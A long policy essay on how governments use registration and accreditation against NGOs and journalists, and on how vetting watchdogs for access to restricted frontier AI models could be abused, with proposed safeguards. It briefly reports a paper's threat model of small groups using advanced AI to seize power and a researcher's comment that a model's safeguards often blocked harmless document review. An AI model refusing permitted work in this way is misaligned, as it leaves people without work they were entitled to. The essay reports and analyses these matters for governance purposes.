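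Estimates of how many groups disappeared differ. *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* reports that the number of local NGOs fell by 25% within two years and the number of human rights NGOs by 90%. The research platform INCLUDE reports a 45% drop for the sector in 2011. The registration counts fit the 25% figure, since local NGOs fell from 2,275 in 2009 to 1,701 in 2011 and international ones only from 266 to 262. The 90% figure may include groups that survived by changing their work, because another account says up to 90% of governance and human rights groups "closed or shifted" their focus.

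There is better evidence on what the surviving NGOs did. *Who Survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2015) found that most local human rights groups had disappeared, and that the remaining NGOs had either renamed their work or moved to permitted subjects. Some described human rights projects as "development". Others moved into services for the poor or training for other NGOs, which cost them more. The international charity Mercy Corps stayed in the country but dropped its conflict resolution work.

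Most "briefcase NGOs", which existed only on paper, also closed, so part of the fall benefited donors and the public. But a government can deregister groups that have no staff or projects without limiting what real NGOs may work on.

In 2019, under Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia replaced its 2009 law and let rights groups take foreign money again. By July 2021 the country had 2,460 registered local organizations, according to ICNL, more than before the 2009 law, although organizations may not be counted the same way under the two laws.

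Seven years after the repeal, ICNL's *From Legal Reform to Institutional Practice* (2026) reported on eleven organizations. Ten called the return of foreign funding the most important change, nine found the rules more predictable, and seven described less self-censorship. The drop in self-censorship supports the idea that the old law had made people hold back. The sample is very small, though, and could not include groups that closed for good after 2009. The eleven still described informal approval steps and delays without written explanation, though the 2019 law requires neither.

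The regulator also kept its power to suspend organizations. In late December 2024 it suspended HRCO, again known as the Ethiopian Human Rights Council, and the Ethiopian Human Rights Defenders Center. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ethiopia*, the regulator alleged that they lacked independence and had exceeded their mandate.

Ethiopia's 2025 draft amendments would have let the authorities ban foreign funding for work on governance and elections, and suspend or dissolve groups on "national security" grounds without appeal (Human Rights Watch, *Ethiopia*, 2025). They came about a year before the election due in June 2026. By October 2025 officials appeared to have softened the draft after NGOs objected, and ICNL still listed it as pending in November 2026.

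Ethiopian authorities tightened press accreditation in the meantime. In February 2026 they revoked the accreditation of Reuters journalists after a critical investigation, according to *Ethiopia* (2026), a statement by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups.

### When governments restrict, and what follows

Countries commonly limit foreign money after a competitive election, as Ethiopia did. *Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) covers laws on foreign aid to NGOs in 153 low- and middle-income countries from 1993 to 2012. Its event-history analysis estimates what made a country more likely to adopt a restrictive law at a given time. One log unit more foreign aid raised the probability of adoption by 6.7%, and the combination of aid and competitive elections raised it by 11%.

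With natural logarithms, one unit means about 2.7 times as much aid. According to OpenGlobalRights' *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?*, 39 of the 153 countries adopted such a law over those twenty years, so in an average year fewer than 2% of the countries without one adopted one. If the increases are proportional, aid and elections raise that small yearly risk only slightly.

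In a panel analysis of all countries with at least 500,000 people from 1990 to 2013, governments facing more competitive legislative elections were more likely to limit foreign funding or ban NGOs from political activity, while those facing more protests were more likely to use violence against activists and NGO staff. The proposed explanation is that laws take months to pass, so they can work against a rival who may win in two years, but a government that wants to clear a protest immediately uses the police. Laws also look like ordinary regulation, which makes condemnation at home and abroad less likely.

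The findings of these two analyses on aid seem to conflict. In the 2016 study, countries that received more aid were more likely to restrict it. In the panel analysis, governments that depended more on aid were less likely to limit foreign funding, though they were no less likely to ban political activity. The difference may arise because the first measured the amount of aid and the second measured dependence on it, and a large inflow can alarm a government that could easily do without the money. Kyrgyz legislators rejected a foreign-agent bill in 2016, and some said the country needed the money for health care and schools. Parliament passed such a law in 2024.

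Countries were also more likely to adopt restrictions when more of their region already had them, and researchers have found almost identical passages in NGO laws from the Middle East and Africa. *Consultation, Co-Optation, and Crackdown* (2025) examines whether restrictions also spread through membership in international organizations that authoritarian governments dominate.

Restrictions also affect how much the outside world hears. Researchers counted which of eleven kinds of restriction each of 159 governments used between 1998 and 2007, from registration hurdles and travel limits to arrests and killings. They compared the count with the number of Urgent Actions, the campaigns that Amnesty International runs on specific cases. International criticism rose at first and then fell:

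- Going from no kinds of restriction to six went with at least 2.8 more campaigns a year, against an average of 1.9.
- Going from six to ten went with at least 1.5 fewer.

A government that expects criticism may tighten its rules in advance, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. The researchers therefore used restrictions from two and three years earlier to predict the current ones, and the curve kept its shape. The fall is more reliable than the rise, because only the fall was statistically significant when they counted Reuters reports that used NGO information rather than counting Amnesty's campaigns.

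Egypt shows how the fall can happen. In 1999 the Egyptian Organization for Human Rights published 17 press statements, nine of them on grave abuses. By then the government had detained its secretary general and frozen its assets, and a new law required permission to receive foreign money. In 2000 the group published six statements, none of them on abuses such as torture. Amnesty, which had relied on the group's testimony, then issued fewer detailed appeals on Egypt.

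Donors could in principle punish governments that pass such laws by cutting their aid. Dupuy and Prakash (2018), in *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?*, examine aid to countries that adopted them. Chaudhry and Heiss, in *Are Donors Really Responding?*, also look at which issues donors fund, across 148 countries from 1981 to 2013. A cut in aid is hard to interpret, because donors may be punishing the government or may have lost the local groups that spent the money. *The Effect of NGO Laws on Bilateral Aid Flows* (Right, Springman and Wibbels 2024) suggests that donors that care about democracy might either give more to advocacy in defiance or back down because work with local partners has become too difficult. In Ethiopia after 2009, many donors remained supportive because they liked the government's focus on development and saw the country as a stable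 ally.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

Russia, Nicaragua and China attract attention because their accreditation systems do so much damage, while press galleries that issue passes fairly get little study. The cases in this comparison are therefore not a random sample, and they show how officials can misuse accreditation but not how often they do.

The wider data suggest that severe restriction is a minority pattern. In the Urgent Actions study, 40 governments used six or more of the eleven kinds of restriction at some point, while 107 never used more than five. The worldwide average was 1.4 kinds in 2016, up from 0.77 in 1998. Even the UN committee approves most new applications immediately. FARA has required registration since 1938 and was misused in the McCarthy era, but it has not closed American civil society.

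Reverse causation is a more serious problem. A government that passes a harsh NGO law has often already been arresting activists, so NGOs might have declined even without the law. Chaudhry and Heiss (2022), in *NGO Repression as a Predictor of Worsening Human Rights Abuses*, concluded that formal laws predict worsening abuses poorly and that how states treat NGOs in practice predicts them better.

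One reason is that a law can go unenforced for years. According to *Measuring Repression through Restrictions on Civil Society*, Egypt did not enforce its NGO rules until 2011, when the military government came under pressure at home and used them to shut NGOs down. Aleksandr Tarnavsky, a sponsor of Russia's 2015 law on "undesirable" organizations, called it a "weapon hanging on the wall" that never fires. The list of such organizations now has hundreds of names, which an observer in 2015 could not have predicted from the law's text alone.

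Ethiopia is the best reason to think that the laws themselves do harm. HRCO worked under the same hostile government before and after the 2009 law. Between the 2005 crackdown and the law, officials arrested and harassed its employees, and three of its investigators fled abroad, but by its own account it still operated at high capacity. It lost four fifths of its staff only after the law cut off its funding. This is compatible with Chaudhry and Heiss's result, because they predicted abuses, while HRCO described its ability to report them.

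Hungary's government was also hostile to foreign-funded groups, but judges, protesters and voters could all check it, and it closed none of them. A registration law will probably do less harm than its text allows when courts and voters have that power. In Nicaragua, where they lacked it, officials closed thousands of groups over ordinary paperwork.

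## What this implies for giving watchdogs access to restricted AI

If a government uses the strongest AI models and the people who oversee it cannot, oversight becomes harder. An agency with such a model might decide ten thousand benefit claims in a week, while the court hearing the appeals and the newspaper investigating the errors still read files one by one. Giving watchdogs the same models would help them keep up. But someone would have to decide which watchdogs qualify, and governments have often used such decisions against their critics.

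### The case for access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. For example, officials or the heads of an AI project could keep for themselves systems that surpass people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They recommend that AI developers share their strongest systems with several independent parties. Courts, legislatures, the press and NGOs are obvious candidates because checking power is already their job.

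Others reach similar conclusions from narrower concerns. *Model access for third parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for "model access parity" between AI companies' employees and outsiders such as safety researchers and auditors. Its author expects the gap in access to grow, mainly because companies may stop releasing their best models or release them months late. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law paper, argues that Congress should have independent technical analysis of the AI systems that federal agencies use, and warns that outside groups do not have equal access to AI tools.

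A gap in access to AI has already appeared between the executive branch and Congress. The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos* reports that on 14 April 2026 the White House budget office told Cabinet departments it was preparing safeguards so that they could use Mythos. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that five months later, Senate staff had three chatbots and no tools that could carry out tasks on their own. The comparison is imperfect because the budget office promised no date, the concern behind its plan was cybersecurity, and the Senate's own sergeant at arms had imposed the limits on its staff.

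There are good reasons to vet anyone who wants a restricted model. A thief who stole a newsroom's login for Mythos could use it to attack a hospital. A foreign intelligence service could set up an NGO to apply. Unauthorized users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, when the company had given access to only about 50 organizations. A three-person rights group will usually have weaker security than a bank. An access scheme has to check who applicants are and whether they can keep the model secure, but it does not have to check what they publish.

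### How each stage could work against critics

If an executive agency runs the scheme, as the justice ministry runs Russia's register, it vets the watchdogs that apply, sets conditions, monitors their use, and renews or sometimes withdraws their access.

The agency must define "watchdog" to decide who is eligible. If it admitted only staff of recognized newsrooms, it would exclude freelancers, as China's press card does. If it barred groups with foreign funding, it would exclude many of the organizations that monitor elections and police. A criterion can also exclude watchdogs without mentioning them. Anthropic chose its first Mythos partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to the LessWrong post, an outside research group with the best security in the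 world would still not have qualified. Most courts and newspapers would not have qualified either.

Vetting lets officials refuse applicants on grounds that are hard to disprove. India can refuse a certificate because an applicant is "likely" to do something undesirable. An AI agency could likewise refuse a newspaper because it is likely to disclose sensitive information, which newspapers that investigate governments regularly do. The agency could also keep asking questions, as India did to the Dalit network at the UN. One question about how a group stores its passwords is reasonable, but a twentieth round of questions probably is not. Delay is especially effective because a new model's advantage is brief. GPT-5.6 was restricted for only thirteen days, so even a request for more documents could have held up a group's application until early access no longer mattered.

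The conditions attached to access may rule out oversight work. Under the order of 2 June 2026, trusted partners get models early to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A newspaper admitted on those terms could break them by using the model to search leaked procurement records for inflated prices. India's new rules put a similar restriction on NGOs, which may teach about constitutional rights only if the teaching is "strictly non-political".

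Conditions on access can also discourage people from complaining. Under the LessWrong post, commenters asked whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could say publicly that a company had denied it the access it needed. A METR researcher answered that they could probably share some things but did not remember the exact policy, and that they expected METR to raise a denial eventually, usually in its report on the model. Another commenter thought it would be "clearly very bad" if evaluators had barred themselves from speaking. This informal exchange does not show that METR had signed away anything. But an organization that needs access to the next model has a reason to keep quiet, just as a foreign bureau in Beijing does when it needs the next visa.

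Monitoring could do more damage than any other stage, because catching misuse requires a record of what users ask the model and what files they give it. If a journalist uploads 4,000 leaked emails from a ministry and asks which officials knew about a contract, the log contains the leak, the suspects and the direction of the investigation. Press cards never gave governments this much information. In Hungary, the duty to help the Sovereignty Protection Office identify anonymous sources was enough to make a source hesitate. Georgian officials demanded 18 months of records from about 100 organizations, which an access agency would not need to do if it could read the logs.

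Renewal lets an agency remove critics gradually. Suppose 100 watchdogs have access, and 20 of them regularly criticize the government. At each of three renewals, the agency refuses 40 per cent of the critics and 10 per cent of the others.

| | Other watchdogs | Critics | Critics' share | Refused at this renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 20% | |
| After first renewal | 72 | 12 | 14% | 16 of 100 (16%) |
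| After second renewal | 65 | 7 | 10% | 12 of 84 (14%) |
| After third renewal | 58 | 4 | 7% | 9 of 72 (13%) |

The agency has approved more than four in five applications every time, and its refusal rate has fallen at each renewal. It could truthfully tell parliament that it was becoming less strict. Yet 16 of the 20 critics are gone, and the agency could give their places to friendlier groups.

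Outsiders who knew the outcome for each applicant could raise the alarm about bias after the first renewal, but they couldn't with only the yearly totals. If the agency had picked its first 16 refusals at random, there would have been only about a 0.3% chance that eight or more were critics. The agency might still have an innocent explanation, such as critics being smaller groups with worse security, so an investigator would have to compare critics with other groups of similar size. The example also leaves out critics who soften their reports to keep their access.

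A government can revoke access without finding wrongdoing. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the Mythos list if circumstances changed. Even temporary measures can disrupt an organization's work. Georgian groups could not pay their staff while their accounts were frozen and prosecutors investigated. A newsroom that had built its document searches around a model would face a milder version of this problem if it lost access. Suspending its access for sixty days before an election might be enough to stop a story.

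An appeal may be decided too late to help. In India, an appeal over a five-year certificate can last longer than the certificate. In early December 2026, a US appeals court had still not ruled on the Associated Press's exclusion from the Oval Office, which began in February 2025. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable 5 ended without a judgment because the government lifted the restriction first. If a court took a year to decide a case about an AI model, the company might no longer sell the model by then.

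### Europe's vetting of researchers

The European Union has a partly similar scheme. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as disinformation. It covers about 25 services, each with more than 45 million EU users (Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Researchers elsewhere have had to rely on the platforms' goodwill. Twitter, now X, ended free research access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the year after (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

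The criteria are in the law. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and request only what is necessary and proportionate for their research. Nothing in this list concerns their opinions. Who applies the criteria depends on the data:

- *Public data.* Since 2023, the platform itself has decided whether to give researchers automated access to what users can already see.
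- *Non-public data.* Since October 2025, a national regulator has decided.

Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, explains how the second route works in Ireland, where most of the platforms have their EU base:

1. The researcher applies to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, or to the regulator at home, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application.
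2. The Irish regulator decides whether the researcher meets the conditions.
3. If so, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The platform can ask for changes, go to mediation, or appeal under Irish broadcasting law within tight time limits.
5. The regulator monitors the researcher afterwards, and can end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

X's handling of researchers' data requests shows what happens under the first route, when the organization under scrutiny chooses who examines it. The European Commission found that X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. X had turned down researchers who could not prove that they would use the data *only* to study systemic risks, but the Commission rejected that reading of the law. The Commission also ruled out conditions about cost, institutional affiliation or being based in the EU, and treated a wait of more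 than two months as unlawful delay, according to the German article *Datenzugang ist kein Plattformprivileg, sondern ein Recht* ("Data access is a right, not a platform privilege"). In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) attributes 40 million of that to the failures over researcher access.

X could hardly claim that the data were dangerous. The access it offered researchers was equivalent to a subscription that anyone could buy for 5,000 dollars a month (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

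Researchers can also enforce Article 40 in court. Democracy Reporting International, an NGO in Berlin, first sued X in 2024 over data on German elections and lost because it had waited too long. German courts usually expect applicants for urgent relief to act within one or two months. The NGO sued again over the Hungarian election of April 2026, and on 17 February a Berlin court ordered X to provide access until 30 June. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, stress that the ruling treats access as a right researchers can claim where they are based. The NGO got its data less than eight weeks before the vote, which is late for studying a campaign but much faster than any appeal in the Indian or UN cases.

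The route through the regulators has produced little so far. When Matheson wrote its guide in 2026, the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any platform to hand over data, and one application had reportedly failed. This may change because the procedure is new, but some of the difficulties are built into it. Applicants have to specify data they have never seen, as *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out, although platforms must now publish inventories. Researchers without money may be unable to afford the application, and without data they struggle to win grants, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025). Researchers who get permission may still receive incomplete data. Stravato Emes cites findings that research interfaces omit about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed.

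Unlike the American lists of 2026, Article 40 gives watchdogs published criteria and a right that judges enforce. The Irish regulator also has little to lose when researchers find fault with Instagram. An executive agency that chose which newsrooms could use Mythos would be choosing its own critics, so its position would be closer to X's than to the regulator's.

One of Article 40's best protections is that researchers who meet the criteria may collect public data automatically without asking the platform first, so a refusal does not stop them. This would not work for a dangerous model, such as one that can break into computers, because someone has to check the researchers before they get access.

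The EU has recently designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so researchers may be able to use Article 40 to study the risks ChatGPT creates. This would not entitle them to use a restricted OpenAI model in their own work.

### Should companies choose instead?

Leaving the choice to AI companies would keep the government out of it, but companies have interests too. A newspaper investigating an AI company would be asking that company for its best tool. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) complain that the 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organizations Anthropic first chose for its programme included no AI accountability group, civil society group or union. They run an alliance of such groups and want it included. The programme's purpose was to repair critical software, which explains much of the selection, and no government made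 Anthropic leave the watchdogs out.

Public bodies also depend on companies' choices. Anthropic denied EU regulators access to Mythos, while OpenAI said it would let the EU use its latest model, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. Watchdogs are safer with several companies that have different policies than with a single gatekeeper, but that advantage disappears if the government approves every company's customers, as it began to do in June.

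Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who works at the frontier. He proposes a well-funded research commons. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes forbidding AI companies to discriminate unfairly between customers, as American law once forbade railroads and telephone companies to do. This rule would help a newsroom that a company had cut off in retaliation, but it would need an exception for dangerous capabilities, and somebody would have to vet the customers who wanted those.

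### When secrecy is justified

Some secrecy protects the public. If the agency published how it detects fronts for foreign intelligence services, the fronts would adapt. A public list of every small NGO with a hacking model would help thieves choose targets. Officials may also be unable to explain a refusal without exposing an informant.

None of this justifies hiding the criteria. In *Sherrill v. Knight*, the judges left the assessment of danger to the Secret Service but still required it to publish its standard and give the facts behind a refusal. If those facts really are secret, a judge with a security clearance could examine them.

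Congress, itself a watchdog, is similarly secretive about its own AI tools. It publishes neither a list of the products it has approved nor the requirements for approval, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

### Will open models make the question irrelevant?

Access to restricted models matters less if anyone can soon download an equally good one. The security experts who signed the open letter of June 2026 also wrote that Chinese open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, were "only months behind the best American models", according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories wanted the government to lift its restrictions, so they had reason to stress how little the restrictions could achieve. If they are right, a watchdog that the government refuses will be able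 to get a comparable model within a year without anyone's permission.

If criminals can download a model in six months, refusing it to a newspaper prevents at most six months of misuse, which weakens the case for restricting watchdogs. But if an election falls within those six months, the newspaper may have to cover it without the model.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on policy. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticizes proposals to deliberately keep open releases behind closed ones. The LessWrong author thought in mid-2026 that the current generation of models might be the last that companies release widely. That looked less likely after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 became public in July. But both cases had shown that a government request or order could keep a product from the public.

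### Do watchdogs need the strongest model?

Watchdogs usually don't need restricted AI. The public version of a strong model is enough for reading court files, comparing budgets or translating testimony. In September 2026, Senate staff could not use agents that anyone could buy. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, told NPR that leaks of Senate data are a significant risk but "not the best reason" for withholding the tools. A watchdog that lacks tools already on sale would gain more from a change in its own rules, or from money for subscriptions, than from a place on a government list.

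Some watchdogs might need access to a restricted model. A newsroom that suspects a government of putting spyware on its reporters' phones might want a model that can analyse malicious code, and the safeguards on a public model could block that work. These safeguards also block harmless work. A researcher who had used Fable 5 for about five days wrote in a LessWrong comment that it blocked strategy research "reasonably often", even when the task was only to review documents. A legislature might also need to test a restricted model itself to judge an agency's claim that the model is safe.

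In that last case the watchdog would be studying the model, which calls for different access. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* had already proposed that outside researchers and auditors examine powerful models. Evaluators often need versions with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 before releasing the model. They do not need permanent accounts for everyday work. A scheme could therefore offer supervised testing to a few experts and ordinary strong models to everyone. Only a small number of watchdogs would then need vetting for continuing use of a dangerous model.

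Even a watchdog with access might get an altered model. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the concern that an authoritarian government could use a pause before release to influence how a model describes the world, though it gives no evidence that this has happened. A newsroom that used a government-approved model to investigate the government would still be wise to compare the model's answers with another model's.

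### Safeguards and their costs

Each of the following safeguards answers a failure in one of the cases, and each would make misuse somewhat easier or harder to stop.

1. *Restrict only the dangerous functions.* Under the UN Human Rights Committee's rule, a shortage of seats can justify accreditation for the press room but not for journalism as a whole. By the same reasoning, a model's hacking ability can justify vetting the people who want that ability, while everyone else gets the model with safeguards. Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an attempt at this. The cost is that more people can try to get around the safeguards, and some will succeed.

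2. *Give courts and legislatures access by statute.* The executive should not accredit the institutions that check it, as member governments accredit NGOs at the UN. A law could entitle each court and each party group in parliament to a fixed number of accounts, so that the majority could not keep the opposition out. Security staff would still vet individual users. Politicians and their aides would hold more accounts, and some of them would be careless.

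3. *Let an independent panel decide on the press and NGOs, on published security criteria.* Russia's justice ministry decides alone, under a definition that covers almost anyone. A panel could ask who controls an applicant, how it protects its accounts and whether it has misused a model, and would have no power to ask about its reporting. Hungary's investigating office also had a president with a long fixed term, so independence depends on who appoints the members. Judges, universities and press associations could each choose some. Such a panel would know less than an intelligence agency about foreign fronts, and a well-prepared front could meet the published criteria.

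4. *Set a deadline.* The Dalit network waited almost fifteen years because nobody at the UN had to decide. The European Commission's two months would be a reasonable maximum for an AI scheme. If the panel missed it, approving the applicant automatically would sometimes hand a dangerous model to someone whom nobody had checked. It would be safer to let the applicant ask a judge to order a decision within a few days, though a busy court might then judge security questions in a hurry.

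5. *Keep the logs away from the government.* Georgia's demands for records show what officials would ask for. The company or an independent custodian could store the logs, software could scan them for signs of hacking, and officials would need a court order to read them. Journalists could still reasonably hesitate to upload a leak. Investigators would also lose time when an attack was under way, which makes this one of the most expensive safeguards on the list.

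6. *Renew access unless there is evidence against the holder.* Indian NGOs have to win their certificates again every five years. In the invented example, a single renewal instead of three would have left the critics with 14% of the places, twice their final share. Security can deteriorate in a few years, so the panel would still need a yearly technical inspection, and it might take longer to notice that a group had come under new control.

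7. *Limit emergency suspensions to two weeks.* Georgian groups lost the use of their accounts without any charge against them. The panel could suspend a suspected misuser immediately, but it would then have to give written facts, hear the reply and persuade a judge. In September 2026 Judge Kelly ruled on the White House ban on CNN, MS NOW and Politico within days of their lawsuit, so courts can work at this speed. If the evidence was classified or still incomplete, a guilty user might get the model back.

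8. *Publish the results and let an auditor see the names.* ISHR could show how the UN committee treats deferred NGOs only because someone had counted its decisions. The panel could publish how many applicants it had approved, refused and kept waiting, by size and type. An auditor bound to secrecy could compare the fate of critics with that of others, which is the test that would expose the agency in the example. This costs little in misuse risk unless the auditor's files leak. The harder problem is to say who counts as a critic, and the auditor should do this from published work and never share the list with the panel.

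9. *Keep more than one way in.* When one company refused the EU, another was willing to help. Watchdogs should be able to apply to several companies, and to a panel in another country if that country's law allows it. The disadvantage is serious, because a spy whom four gatekeepers had turned away would need to fool only the fifth. Gatekeepers could warn each other about proven misuse, provided that the applicant saw the warning and could contest it. Without that condition, the warnings could become a shared blacklist.
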